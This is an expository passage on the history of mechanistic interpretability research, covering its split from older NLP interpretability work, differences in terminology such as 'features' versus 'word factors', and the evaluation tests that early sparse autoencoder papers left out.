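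In *Mechanistic?* (2024), Naomi Saphra and Sarah Wiegreffe give a history of the divide between the mechanistic interpretability and NLP communities. They describe how the mechanistic community grew up alongside the older NLP one, which had studied the internals of language models for years. They also found that interpretability researchers use the word "mechanistic" in four ways. The narrowest technical sense requires a claim about causes inside the model, and a broader one covers any study of a model's internals. The word can also refer to the mechanistic interpretability community or to interpretability as a whole.

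The citation record partly fits this account. The Conjecture report, which came from the newer community, cited work in mathematics and neuroscience but not in NLP. The separation had weakened by late 2023, when Bricken and colleagues listed five papers on word vectors. The essay by credwood shows that someone interested in Anthropic's work could find the BERT study and build on it.

Different vocabulary made the older work harder to find. Arora and colleagues wrote about "atoms of discourse", Zhang and colleagues about "word factors" and Yun and colleagues about "transformer factors", while later researchers wrote about "features". A search for "polysemanticity" would not find papers on "polysemy", although both words concern one unit with several meanings. The new term was still useful because polysemy is a property of words, and a neuron can respond to Korean text and academic citations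 without any word having two senses.

The first sparse autoencoder papers on language models suffered more from omitting earlier tests than from failing to credit earlier work. Researchers who work on word vectors had routinely compared their sparse codes with the original vectors, and had checked whether people could pick out an unrelated word inserted among a feature's top words. The first sparse autoencoder papers compared features mainly with neurons and with the directions found by other unsupervised methods. These comparisons show whether a dictionary is easier to interpret than its alternatives, but not whether someone who wants to detect or change a concept needs a dictionary. Broad tests of that on large models came in 2025, after Anthropic, OpenAI and Google DeepMind had trained dictionaries with up to tens of millions of features.
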